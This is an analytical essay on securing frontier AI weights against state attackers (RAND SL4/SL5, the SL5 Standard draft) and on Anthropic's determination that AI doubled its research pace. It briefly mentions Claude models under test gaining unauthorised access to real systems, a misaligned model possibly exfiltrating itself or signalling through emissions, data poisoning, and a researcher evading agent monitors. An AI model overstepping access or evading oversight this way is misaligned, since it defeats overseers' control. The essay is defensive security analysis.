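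The result also depends on the intruder being unable to alter the records, predict which answers the developer will check, take over the checking server, or send data out by another route, such as the timing of messages or a stolen disk. A team of 100 with a year would try these routes too. A developer can make the checking server harder to reach by disconnecting it from outside networks. It also has a commercial reason to run the system, since the same comparisons reveal ordinary bugs. Rinberg and colleagues present the method as part of a move from SL3 to SL4, which seems a fair description if the remaining SL4 measures are in place.

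### Where developers stand

Anthropic has said fairly directly that it does not have this kind of security. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's account on rud.is, reports that the company's ASL-3 protections are not meant to stop states that combine several new zero-days in an attack, or the insiders the company had already excluded. Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets that higher bar.

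Anthropic did not use RAND's term for the standard, but the attackers it described are similar to those in SL4. RAND requires four layers of defence at SL4 because states have so many zero-days. Anthropic's statement about itself is good evidence, because it has little reason to understate its own security. Its statement about competitors is weaker evidence, because it can't inspect their systems and it looks better if nobody else has done more.

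The same Risk Report lists ten controls. Besides those Anthropic described when it activated ASL-3, they include restrictions on where its cloud storage can be, hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts, and rules that reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations. Most of the ten resemble measures that RAND places at SL2 or SL3. The limits on outgoing data and the list of approved programs come closer to SL4, depending on how strict they are and whether hardware enforces them. The list does not include confidential computing or four independent layers, although Anthropic may have controls it keeps secret.

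Anthropic left its caveats about six of the ten controls out of the public version, and according to rud.is, readers can't tell which six. Anthropic has also removed passages from the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid helping attackers. This is a reasonable precaution, and RAND's SL4 measures include keeping such details confidential. But it makes outside auditors more important, because a developer approaching SL4 will probably publish less about its defences.

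In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think the errors posed a significant danger with that model, but said the same standard of rigour would be "insufficient for more capable future models". Seven months later, it determined that it had met its threshold for automated research.

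Also in April, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview. They could use that model for about two weeks before Anthropic found out. Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes, and the contractors did not get any weights. If a theft of weights went unnoticed for two weeks, a limit of 10 megabits per second would be too high, since a terabyte could be copied out at that rate in nine days. Anthropic presumably watches its weights more closely than a supplier's platform, but outsiders can't check this.

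Estimates from outside the companies are less specific. Many of RAND's experts believed organisations already had many of the lower-level measures in place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have a separate scale for protecting research ideas, and they think most frontier developers may already follow practices close to its two lowest levels. They expect the fourth level to fundamentally change how a company operates, and say some of the measures might need government help. Weights are easier to protect than ideas because a company can keep them in a few places.

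RAND expects that securing weights at SL5 will require help from national security agencies, but it does not say this about SL4. Its list for SL4 suggests that a rich company could do most of the work itself, apart from the gaps in GPUs and confidential computing. The main obstacles would then be time and the effect on research and sales. RAND advises any organisation that must move up several levels in a few years to begin the slowest parts of the higher levels while it is still completing the lower ones.

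As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. In 2024 RAND counted one known leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing the spread of a Meta model online in 2023 and a leak that the French company Mistral confirmed in 2024. In both cases, someone passed on copies that the company had given to outsiders. The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence of good security. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of major state operations they knew about had never become public. Stealing a copy also leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft.

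### AI and the strength of attackers

RAND defined SL4 by the attacker it should stop, and AI is making attackers more capable. RAND says its description of the attacker's people, time and money takes precedence over the label "leading cyber-capable institutions". Read literally, this sets SL4 at a year's work by 100 people. If AI allowed ten people to do that work, a criminal gang might be able to mount an SL4 operation, and a state with 100 people could mount an operation far beyond SL4.

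RAND expected its measures to need revision, and its estimates of attackers' abilities are for 2024. A developer that implemented every measure on RAND's SL4 list by 2027 might still fall short of SL4 against that year's attackers. Any claim to have reached SL4 should therefore include a date and a recent test in which people try to break in using the best available AI tools.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 through August 2026 in which criminals and others misused the company's models. Anthropic argues that the danger is greater across whole operations than in the discovery of new flaws alone. AI lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. This matters for RAND's scale, which measures attackers largely by their staff, time and money.

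Mythos Preview made the change more visible. It was so good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws that Anthropic limited it to selected defenders (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, 2026). Models have also shown such skills outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

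AI that is better at exploiting known flaws is a problem even if it finds no new ones. When a software company releases a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack anyone who has not installed it. RAND's SL3 rules allow two days to install critical updates on employees' devices and seven on the systems that serve customers, and the SL4 list does not shorten these periods. If AI can turn a patch into a working attack within hours, seven days is too long to leave customer-serving systems unpatched.

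Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect. According to rud.is, the August Risk Report gives three reasons. Developers keep adding computing power from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to attack. AI models' abilities are improving faster than defences. And as developers close off easier ways of copying a model's abilities, for example by checking customers more strictly, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

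RAND's list of 38 attack methods includes exploiting weaknesses in encryption, and AI might help attackers find more of these weaknesses. Developers rely on encryption to protect weights in storage, to move them between data centres and to check who is logging in. A state could record encrypted weights now and decrypt them later if someone found a weakness in the encryption method. Switching to a new method would not protect the weights the state had already recorded. Guards, isolated machines and hardware limits on outgoing data would still work because they do not depend on encryption, so a developer with four independent layers of security could still have three after such a discovery.

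AI could help defenders most with the parts of SL4 that take a lot of skilled labour. RAND wants the developer to reduce the critical code to an amount that people can review completely, test that code continually, and investigate every communication that doesn't fit a known pattern. AI systems can do much of this work at a scale that a team of 100 could not. The developer can immediately repair any flaws that AI finds in its own code, but it must wait for the manufacturers to provide repairs for flaws in GPUs and network cards.

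AI systems used for defence need access to sensitive material, and attackers may try to exploit them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with wide access could reveal information to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. An attacker who took over that employee's account could use the assistant to get the same information. The assistant therefore needs tight limits on what it can read, although these may make it less useful for defence.

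Frontier developers have one advantage over almost everyone else, which is that they can use a new model to search their own systems for flaws before any outsider has a model as good. How much this helps depends on how quickly they fix the flaws and whether they keep the model's weights secure in the meantime, since anyone who stole the weights would have the same tool.

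## Security against a state's top-priority operation, RAND SL5

SL5 is the highest level on RAND's scale. A system reaches it if it would plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that introduced the scale, describes such an operation as roughly 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their expertise is years ahead of anything public, and they can use infrastructure and access the state has built up over decades. Even the most advanced states mount only a handful of these operations.

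The SL5 attacker has ten times the staff and a hundred times the money of the SL4 attacker. The extra time may matter as much. A team with five years, unlike one with a single year, can create weaknesses instead of relying on those it finds, for example by getting a graduate hired at the developer and waiting for them to be promoted, or by altering a component while its manufacturer is still designing it.

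### How the attacker differs from SL4's

RAND's experts rated how feasible each method of theft is for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The ratings describe a single operation against an average technology company. They are rough averages, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers.

| Method | Standard state operation (SL4) | Top-priority operation (SL5) |
|---|---|---|
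| Tampering with services and equipment the company uses | 5 | 5 |
| Using unknown software flaws in bulk | 4 | 5 |
| Bribing employees | 4 | 5 |
| Getting the state's own candidate hired | 3 | 5 |
| Evading physical access controls | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 2 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 2 | 4 |
| Reading signals that leak from equipment | 2 | 3 |

The stronger attacker's ratings rise most for planting employees, getting past guards and locks, and reaching isolated networks. These abilities threaten the isolated machines and guarded rooms that SL4 relies on heavily.

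RAND's SL5 keeps all the SL4 measures and raises the number of independent layers of defence from four to eight. Weights that aren't serving customers stay on a completely isolated network. Anyone who goes near them is supervised, even with permission to be there. The company has no backup way to recover its encryption keys, so it would lose the model if it lost them. The model takes the same time over every answer, because variations in timing can leak information. Software and hardware come from inside the company or from an extremely reliable supplier. Executives and employees who handle sensitive material get personal protection. Engineers may not plug in an outside device to diagnose a service failure.

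### What RAND thought was missing

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that implementing all the measures would probably require help from the national security community. The obstacle was mostly engineering. RAND's list excluded measures that needed novel research or might prove infeasible, but several of those it included still had to be developed. Off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice were not enough to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

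The main gap was therefore in serving customers. RAND recommended developing a device like a hardware security module, a sealed unit that holds encryption keys and uses them on request but never releases them. An AI version would hold the model's weights and answer prompts but have no command for reading the weights out. This is much harder to build, because a key is tiny while a frontier model takes up terabytes and runs on many chips at once. RAND suggested that developing and installing the critical measures might take five years, and was unsure that anyone would do so unprompted.

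Experts still consider this device important. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked the most important areas of work. A tamper-proof module for weights came eighth, and confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is using it, came fourth. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, but neither item is a testing service.

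RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) changed the 2024 judgement for inference, which means running a finished model to get answers. It concluded that developers could build SL5 data centres for inference "today using proven technologies". The design divides the building's computers into strictly separate parts. Data passes between them through diodes, which physically limit it to one direction, and engineers use mathematical proofs to check the rules for each crossing.

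Such a data centre would have few connections, fixed software and very restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and says the next step is detailed design and prototyping. Its conclusion therefore rests on a design that has not been built. The design covers only finished models, but a thief can also take weights during training, when researchers constantly change their software.

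### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written for the SL5 Task Force, sets out a plan for protecting a whole AI laboratory. The task force is a nonprofit effort, founded in March 2025, of about 100 security engineers and other specialists from AI developers, data-centre companies and government. The named contributors include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

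The document is a first draft, dated March 2026 and posted that May. It covers only the requirements that take years to prepare, and it is mainly meant for a developer approaching fully automated AI research. It addresses theft of the weights, theft of research ideas, and sabotage of the models. It does not yet include measures specifically against a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems, although many of its barriers would hinder such a model.

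The physical requirements are the most familiar, because governments already know how to build such rooms. Buildings would follow the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling would form an enclosure without gaps or windows, and people would enter through two interlocking doors so that nobody could slip in behind them. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones would stay outside. Racks that hold the weights would have shielding that cuts radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power, partly because an advanced model might vary its equipment's emissions to send messages. Thiergart and colleagues are less sure how much of the shielding an AI data centre needs, and whether certification by the company's own security chief is worth much compared with a government inspection.

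Vetting staff is harder for a private company. The draft sorts employees into five sensitivity levels. All employees fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the top two levels also require interviews with the employee and people who know them. Employees must report foreign contacts from the third level up and travel from the fourth. At the fifth, they also accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private substitute for government clearances, but they don't know whether it is enough or how closely a company may monitor its staff under California and Illinois privacy laws.

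The draft's rules on staff and buildings are also hard to apply together. Anyone using the protected network must work in a secure room, where only level-5 employees may be without an escort, and only in groups of two or more. Yet the draft describes level 5 as intended for custodians of the weights. A developer with several hundred researchers would have to clear most of them to level 5 or escort them all day.

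The draft requires the network to be completely separated from the outside world. Within the network, "weight enclaves" contain the machines that train and run the most dangerous models. An enclave runs only code that staff have tested and signed, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. This would slow interpretability researchers, who often work by trial and error. Experiments that the AI designs run outside the enclave, in confined environments with few privileges. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, as at SL4, but the draft does not set a figure.

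Each enclave must fit in one building, and any transfer above the limit must travel on encrypted disks. Developers that train a model across several sites would struggle with this rule, because the sites must keep exchanging updates. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges by disk as a speculative workaround for one type of training. The wider research network may connect buildings through two encryption devices in series, made by different companies so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. It is an open question whether such a link can withstand an attack by a state over long distances.

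AI developers depend on chipmakers to meet the hardware requirements. An AI chip must block access by its host computer, encrypt what it sends to other chips, reject unsigned code and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips only partly meet these requirements. They rely on the host computer's processor to isolate memory and verify code, and the security of commercial chips does not cover physical attacks.

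Even a chip that runs only approved operations can leak data if an attacker controls their order. For example, one operation might copy the model's weights to another area of memory, and a second might then send out the contents of that area. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, addresses this by having the chip check that operations follow an approved sequence. Alternatively, the developer can merge many small operations into a few larger ones and verify that no combination of them leaks data. This doesn't require the chipmaker's help, but it makes the developer's own software more complex. Irregular and Anthropic have published a paper on designing confidential systems for inference, but developers have to negotiate for a chip's security features years in advance because those features must be in place before manufacturing begins.

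The draft's supply chain rules require developers to keep an inventory of suppliers, pass their security terms on to subcontractors, inspect components for tampering and test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. These methods exist, but a well-hidden change to a chip's design could bypass every other protection. RAND's version of SL5 goes further and limits developers to in-house or extremely reliable suppliers. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a conference talk, that there was no time to move the supply chain to the United States, so other controls would have to compensate.

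The draft also treats training data as part of the supply chain, because an attacker can plant material that changes how a model behaves. The draft would hold new data in a separate area while software screens it and people review suspicious items. Of the draft's requirements, securing training data most clearly needs new science. Thiergart and colleagues write that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers and that a full solution requires breakthroughs. This gap matters more for sabotage than for theft, so a developer might protect its weights well without closing it.

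### Why an internal model is easier to protect

A public model must constantly answer requests from strangers. Attackers can use those requests to look for flaws in the software and collect the answers to train an imitation. Thieves can also hide stolen data in the large volume of legitimate traffic. Serving millions of people takes a lot of hardware, often in many buildings, and each copy of the weights needs the same protection.

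A company that uses a model only internally can disconnect it from the internet, keep the copies in a few buildings and vet every user. It can also switch the system off when something looks wrong, without disrupting customers. Thiergart and colleagues expect this approach to make more economic sense as AI automates research, because more of a model's value will come from work inside the company. A developer could then keep its strongest model in isolation and sell a weaker one. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) also argues for starting with internal models. It judges frontier companies' security to be broadly equivalent to SL3.

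Internal use can still produce a lot of traffic. Suppose 1,000 AI agents in an enclave each write 50 tokens a second, at 17 bits per token. Together they produce 850,000 bits a second, about 67 times RAND's example cap for a one-terabyte model. If a developer allowed that much data out, an intruder could remove all the weights in 109 days, or a copy compressed to a quarter of the size in 27 days.

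Most of the agents' text would therefore have to stay in the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave, or combining results. The strongest model could also send out only an experiment plan for a less capable model outside to carry out. Each measure reduces traffic but makes the work slower or less convenient to supervise, since people outside see less of what the agents wrote.

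### How long it would take

In the May 2025 talk, Thiergart said the Task Force aimed to make SL5 an option for US developers within three years, and ideally sooner. This means having the buildings, chips and procedures ready for a company to activate. The target in the 2026 draft is 2028 or 2029, with activation within six months of a decision. Six months may be acceptable when AI is progressing at its normal pace. But if progress has doubled in speed, as in one version of Anthropic's threshold for automated research, a developer would make a year's worth of normal progress during the wait.

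Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND report, proposed a national programme in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025). The White House would coordinate two to three years of work on hardware, software, personnel, buildings and security operations. Like the Task Force, Nevo wants the tools to be ready even if developers don't use them all immediately.

| Who and when | What would be ready | By when |
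|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Critical measures against the strongest attackers | Perhaps five years, so about 2029 |
| Thiergart, May 2025 | The option of SL5 | Within three years, so by mid-2028 |
| Nevo, 2025 | The option of SL5, through a national programme | Two to three years after starting |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | The option of SL5, with six months to activate it | 2028 or 2029 |
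| Anthropic, October 2026 | Most items on a list of security improvements, with no RAND level named | July 2027 |

Most of these dates are targets set by people who want the work done, so they should carry less weight than forecasts. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the Task Force, wrote on its project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that on the default path AI would probably reach the thresholds for automated research before SL5 existed. Anthropic's determination in November 2026 bears this out for one developer. According to MATS's *Guy*, a profile of a Task Force engineer, the team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers and still aims for 2028.

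Anthropic has been running two experimental security projects, which it calls "moonshots". One is a mock research environment under extreme security, and the other is a way to check that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic selected and began both by April 2, 2026. In May it moved the deadline for the first phase from May 15 to September 30 to free their staff and resources for more ordinary improvements. It also said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

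On October 19 Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the first-phase goals of both projects. It had built prototype environments, run its own workloads in them to test how much they reduced productivity, and studied which systems would take longest to change. It had not built matching physical security. It planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future" and had begun putting some of the necessary controls into production. A prototype of the output check was working on real traffic. While building the check, Anthropic began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic, which revealed one rare, harmless error.

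This is useful progress, especially in learning what isolation costs, although Anthropic has not published a figure. It is still well short of SL5. Without matching physical security, an isolated network is exposed to break-ins and planted employees, which top-priority operations are very good at using. In the same update, Anthropic added the physical security of its data centres to its July 2027 goal. It did not say whether it had become more optimistic about moving all its research onto isolated networks.

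The ordinary improvements were probably the right choice in May. A developer near SL3 gains little from shielded racks if an attacker can still get in through an unpatched server. But chips and buildings take years, so a developer that finishes the basics before starting on them will reach SL5 later than any date in the table.

### Can anyone keep a file from a determined state?

Some security specialists think SL5 is unrealistic. People and machines must be able to use the weights every day, and a state can bribe, threaten or replace the people and tamper with the machines. It needs to succeed only once. Past breaches give this view some support. RAND notes severe ones at several US intelligence agencies, at Google and Microsoft, and in Iran's nuclear programme, all of which had invested heavily in security. The specialists add that a developer that accepted strict enough controls would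 fall behind, and a less careful company would take the lead.

Supporters of SL5 can accept most of this, because they are asking only for a good chance of holding out for a limited time. Suppose a defence has an 85% chance of resisting one top-priority operation for two years. Its chance of holding falls to 61% if three states each try independently over that period, or if one state keeps trying for six years at the same odds. Such a defence would be poor at protecting a permanent secret but could be very valuable during a short period of rapid progress, provided that people use the time to find better protections. Thiergart similarly argues that no system could contain a superintelligent model indefinitely, but that strong containment could give people time to find other solutions.

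The large size of the weights also helps defenders. If hardware sets a low limit on the rate of outgoing data, stealing the weights over the network takes years, so a thief has to get someone into the building or tamper with the equipment. Both are riskier for a state than hacking from abroad. Research ideas lack this protection, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 ways to steal them.

The 85% figure is an illustration, and nobody knows how to measure the real one. Attack tests can show that a defence fails, but surviving a few of them is weak evidence that a system would withstand 1,000 specialists with years to prepare and unpublished techniques. RAND's wording, that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, reflects this uncertainty. A developer may be able to build an SL5 system before it can give outsiders good evidence that it meets the standard.

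### What government help would bring and cost

A government can check job applicants against its intelligence files and warn developers about planned attacks. It has encryption devices certified to a higher standard than commercial ones, access to trusted chip factories, and anti-tampering techniques that it has been reluctant to share. It can also threaten to retaliate. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the top priority.

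Nevo also proposes that the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA test important AI systems every three months by attacking them, using unknown flaws, break-ins and deception. Commercial testers cannot fully imitate a leading state, so these exercises would give some of the best available evidence about whether a defence works. Developers would have to fix critical problems quickly.

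Underinvestment by companies is another reason to involve the government. Nevo argues that companies spend too little on security because they would suffer only part of the harm from a theft or sabotage, and because a company that spends heavily when its rivals don't will fall behind them. The proposal begins with a feasibility study and small pilot data centres that only run finished models. These could also protect a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. Full-scale SL5 data centres would follow, owned by the government and operated with companies, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. RAND's 2026 finding that existing technology is good enough for running finished models makes starting with the pilots look even more sensible.

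Federal work has begun on a smaller scale. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft from the US standards institute, analyses threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security, and makes basic recommendations. The draft is useful groundwork, but it does not provide the vetting, intelligence or buildings that SL5 requires.

Government security methods could slow developers down a great deal. Thiergart says that US clearances take too long for the AI industry and that compartmentalizing information, as intelligence agencies do, would reduce productivity too much. Many technical employees are not US citizens, and some of them would be hard to replace. A citizens-only rule might improve security in theory but drive out the people who build the models and the defences. Nevo suggests adapting screening to the industry, perhaps with changes to employment law, and cites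 the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent.

Government control of the weights is a more serious concern. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* concludes that government involvement is probably necessary but carries its own risks. RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign state, and warns that developers have a much harder time where intelligence services use state power against targets in their own country. A government that owned the building and vetted the staff could probably get the weights without stealing them. Secrecy could make this worse by shutting out independent auditors who could otherwise report misuse.

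How much control a company gives up depends on the kind of government help it accepts. Vetting, threat warnings and attack tests would fill some of the worst gaps while letting the company keep control of the weights. Under government ownership, the state would pay for buildings that companies may not be willing to finance alone, but the arrangement would be difficult to reverse. Before any weights were moved in, it would need legal limits on who may use the models, and outside inspectors with the clearances to check that those limits were followed.

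## Controls for AI that can automate AI research

Once AI does much of a developer's research, an insider, whether a person or an AI system, can alter the next model faster than colleagues can check the changes, and a hostile customer can buy access to the equivalent of a research team. Even perfect protection of the weights would not prevent either. Anthropic's automated-research threshold therefore calls for controls on insiders and customers as well as security against theft.

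### Replacement and acceleration

Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models could replace its research staff at competitive cost, or if its pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of AI. A jump that came entirely from a new data centre would not count. Anthropic measures the doubling against both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

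In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each normally triple in a year, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain in a year is 81-fold (9 × 9). If AI speeds up the search for better methods but computing power still only triples, reaching that gain takes a 27-fold improvement in methods (81 ÷ 3), or three normal years of improvement in one.

Tripling the pace of discovery takes far more than tripling researchers' output, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter equally. In this model, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and computing power. If computing power grows as usual, labour has to become nine times as productive to triple the pace,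 since √9 = 3. If AI doubled researchers' output, methods would improve about 1.41 times as fast. In Anthropic's example, the year's total gain would then be about 14-fold, and overall progress would be only about 21% faster.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, estimates a speedup of four to nine times after allowing for uncertainty. She then raises the figure to perhaps ten, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. A tenfold speedup means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than ten researchers working in parallel.

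There is only weak evidence of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers each produced 8 times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the figure still implied more than twice the output per researcher, provided that the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, participants put the median gain in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged a fourfold speedup very unlikely.

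By autumn, according to Cotra, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a roughly 12-fold gain from internal models. That fits Cotra's estimate, but people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. Either the staff became much faster within a few months, the economic model overstates the gain needed to explain the acceleration, or something besides AI explains more of the acceleration.

### From "less than a factor of 2" to the determination

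Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that AI had not caused the 2025 speedup, but thought AI had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. It was less sure of its assessment than in earlier reports. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

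The private version put the acceleration closer to the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

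The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. "Less than a factor of 2" described the estimate accurately, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

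METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day, November 5. Staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The table gives METR's results, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

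| METR's estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Index scores of Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

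METR offered two explanations for why the figure across all developers was lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, making the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. That is enough for the policy, which requires only that AI be a substantial cause of the doubling. Other causes can also be large, however. A new kind of model can speed up progress even if people do all the research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem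 at length before answering.

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's case. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. This makes the assessment more credible than a company's own announcement, but readers have to trust METR's reading of data that METR described as open to several interpretations.

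Anthropic made the determination in the documents for its share offering. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of those documents. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

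A share offering gives a company conflicting incentives, because investors may pay more if its research is speeding up but can also sue over a risk that it knew about and did not disclose. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

The system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2 is dated one day before the filing. Anthropic wrote in it that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing the research staff. That is compatible with the filing, because acceleration refers to the company's progress from model to model, and the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. A finished model also reflects research done months earlier, so it can look ordinary while work on its successors is speeding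 up.

Relying on expectations lets a developer act before benchmarks confirm the change, but it also makes the determination harder to examine. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when it expected it. Its forecasts were among the material that METR could not share.

The wording also creates a gap in the policy. Anthropic requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold but none of its current models has, the requirement may not yet apply. METR has been reviewing the reports anyway, so the gap matters little unless Anthropic stops inviting METR to do so.

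### How much research the models can do

Tests of individual models support the system card's judgement on replacement. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

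METR also acknowledged that the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on what the model could do. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it therefore relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

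By November METR had harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that METR had earlier found the length of tasks leading models could complete was doubling every four months, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially in the new results. Models did worse at judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

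These results explain how progress could double even though nobody is close to being replaced. Much of AI research is writing code, running experiments and making programs faster. The models are very good at all three, but people still choose most of the research questions. This helps with control because it keeps people involved in the most consequential choices, but it results from a weakness in the models that developers are trying to fix.

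In its safety roadmap, Anthropic said it could plausibly reach this point as early as the start of 2027, and it expected to finish most of its preparations by then. By November 10, it had completed its red-teaming goal and its proposals for policymakers, and had broadly completed the first phase of its experimental security projects. Automated investigation of attacks and central records of AI development were not due until January 1. Anthropic had retired its alignment goal in October while it considered a replacement.

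### Complete records of AI development

Anthropic calls its plan for internal monitoring "eyes on everything". The company would collect records of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training that conflicts with Claude's constitution, the public document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. People could then investigate whatever the AI flagged, and could also use the records to reconstruct how a model came to be the way it is.

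Much of the technology for these controls is ordinary. Companies already log code changes and file access, and AI can read far more of those logs than people can. Anthropic already monitors its AI agents, but METR (2026) reported in June that one of its researchers, who spent weeks inside the company playing the part of a misbehaving model, got past the existing monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this very hard because monitors would probably catch them while they were planning.

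Comprehensive coverage is still only planned. The roadmap's deadline is January 1, 2027, 52 days after the determination, and its goal for that date is "moving toward" the state that the policy commits Anthropic to achieving. At double the normal pace, 52 days would bring more than three months of normal progress.

The number of false alarms will probably determine how much human attention each warning gets. Suppose AI agents complete a million tasks a day, one of them is sabotage, and the reviewing system wrongly flags one honest task in a thousand. Examining the roughly 1,000 false alarms each day, at ten minutes each, takes 21 people working eight-hour days, which a large developer can afford. If the agents' work grows tenfold, the developer needs about 210 people or a reviewing system that wrongly flags only one honest task in 10,000.

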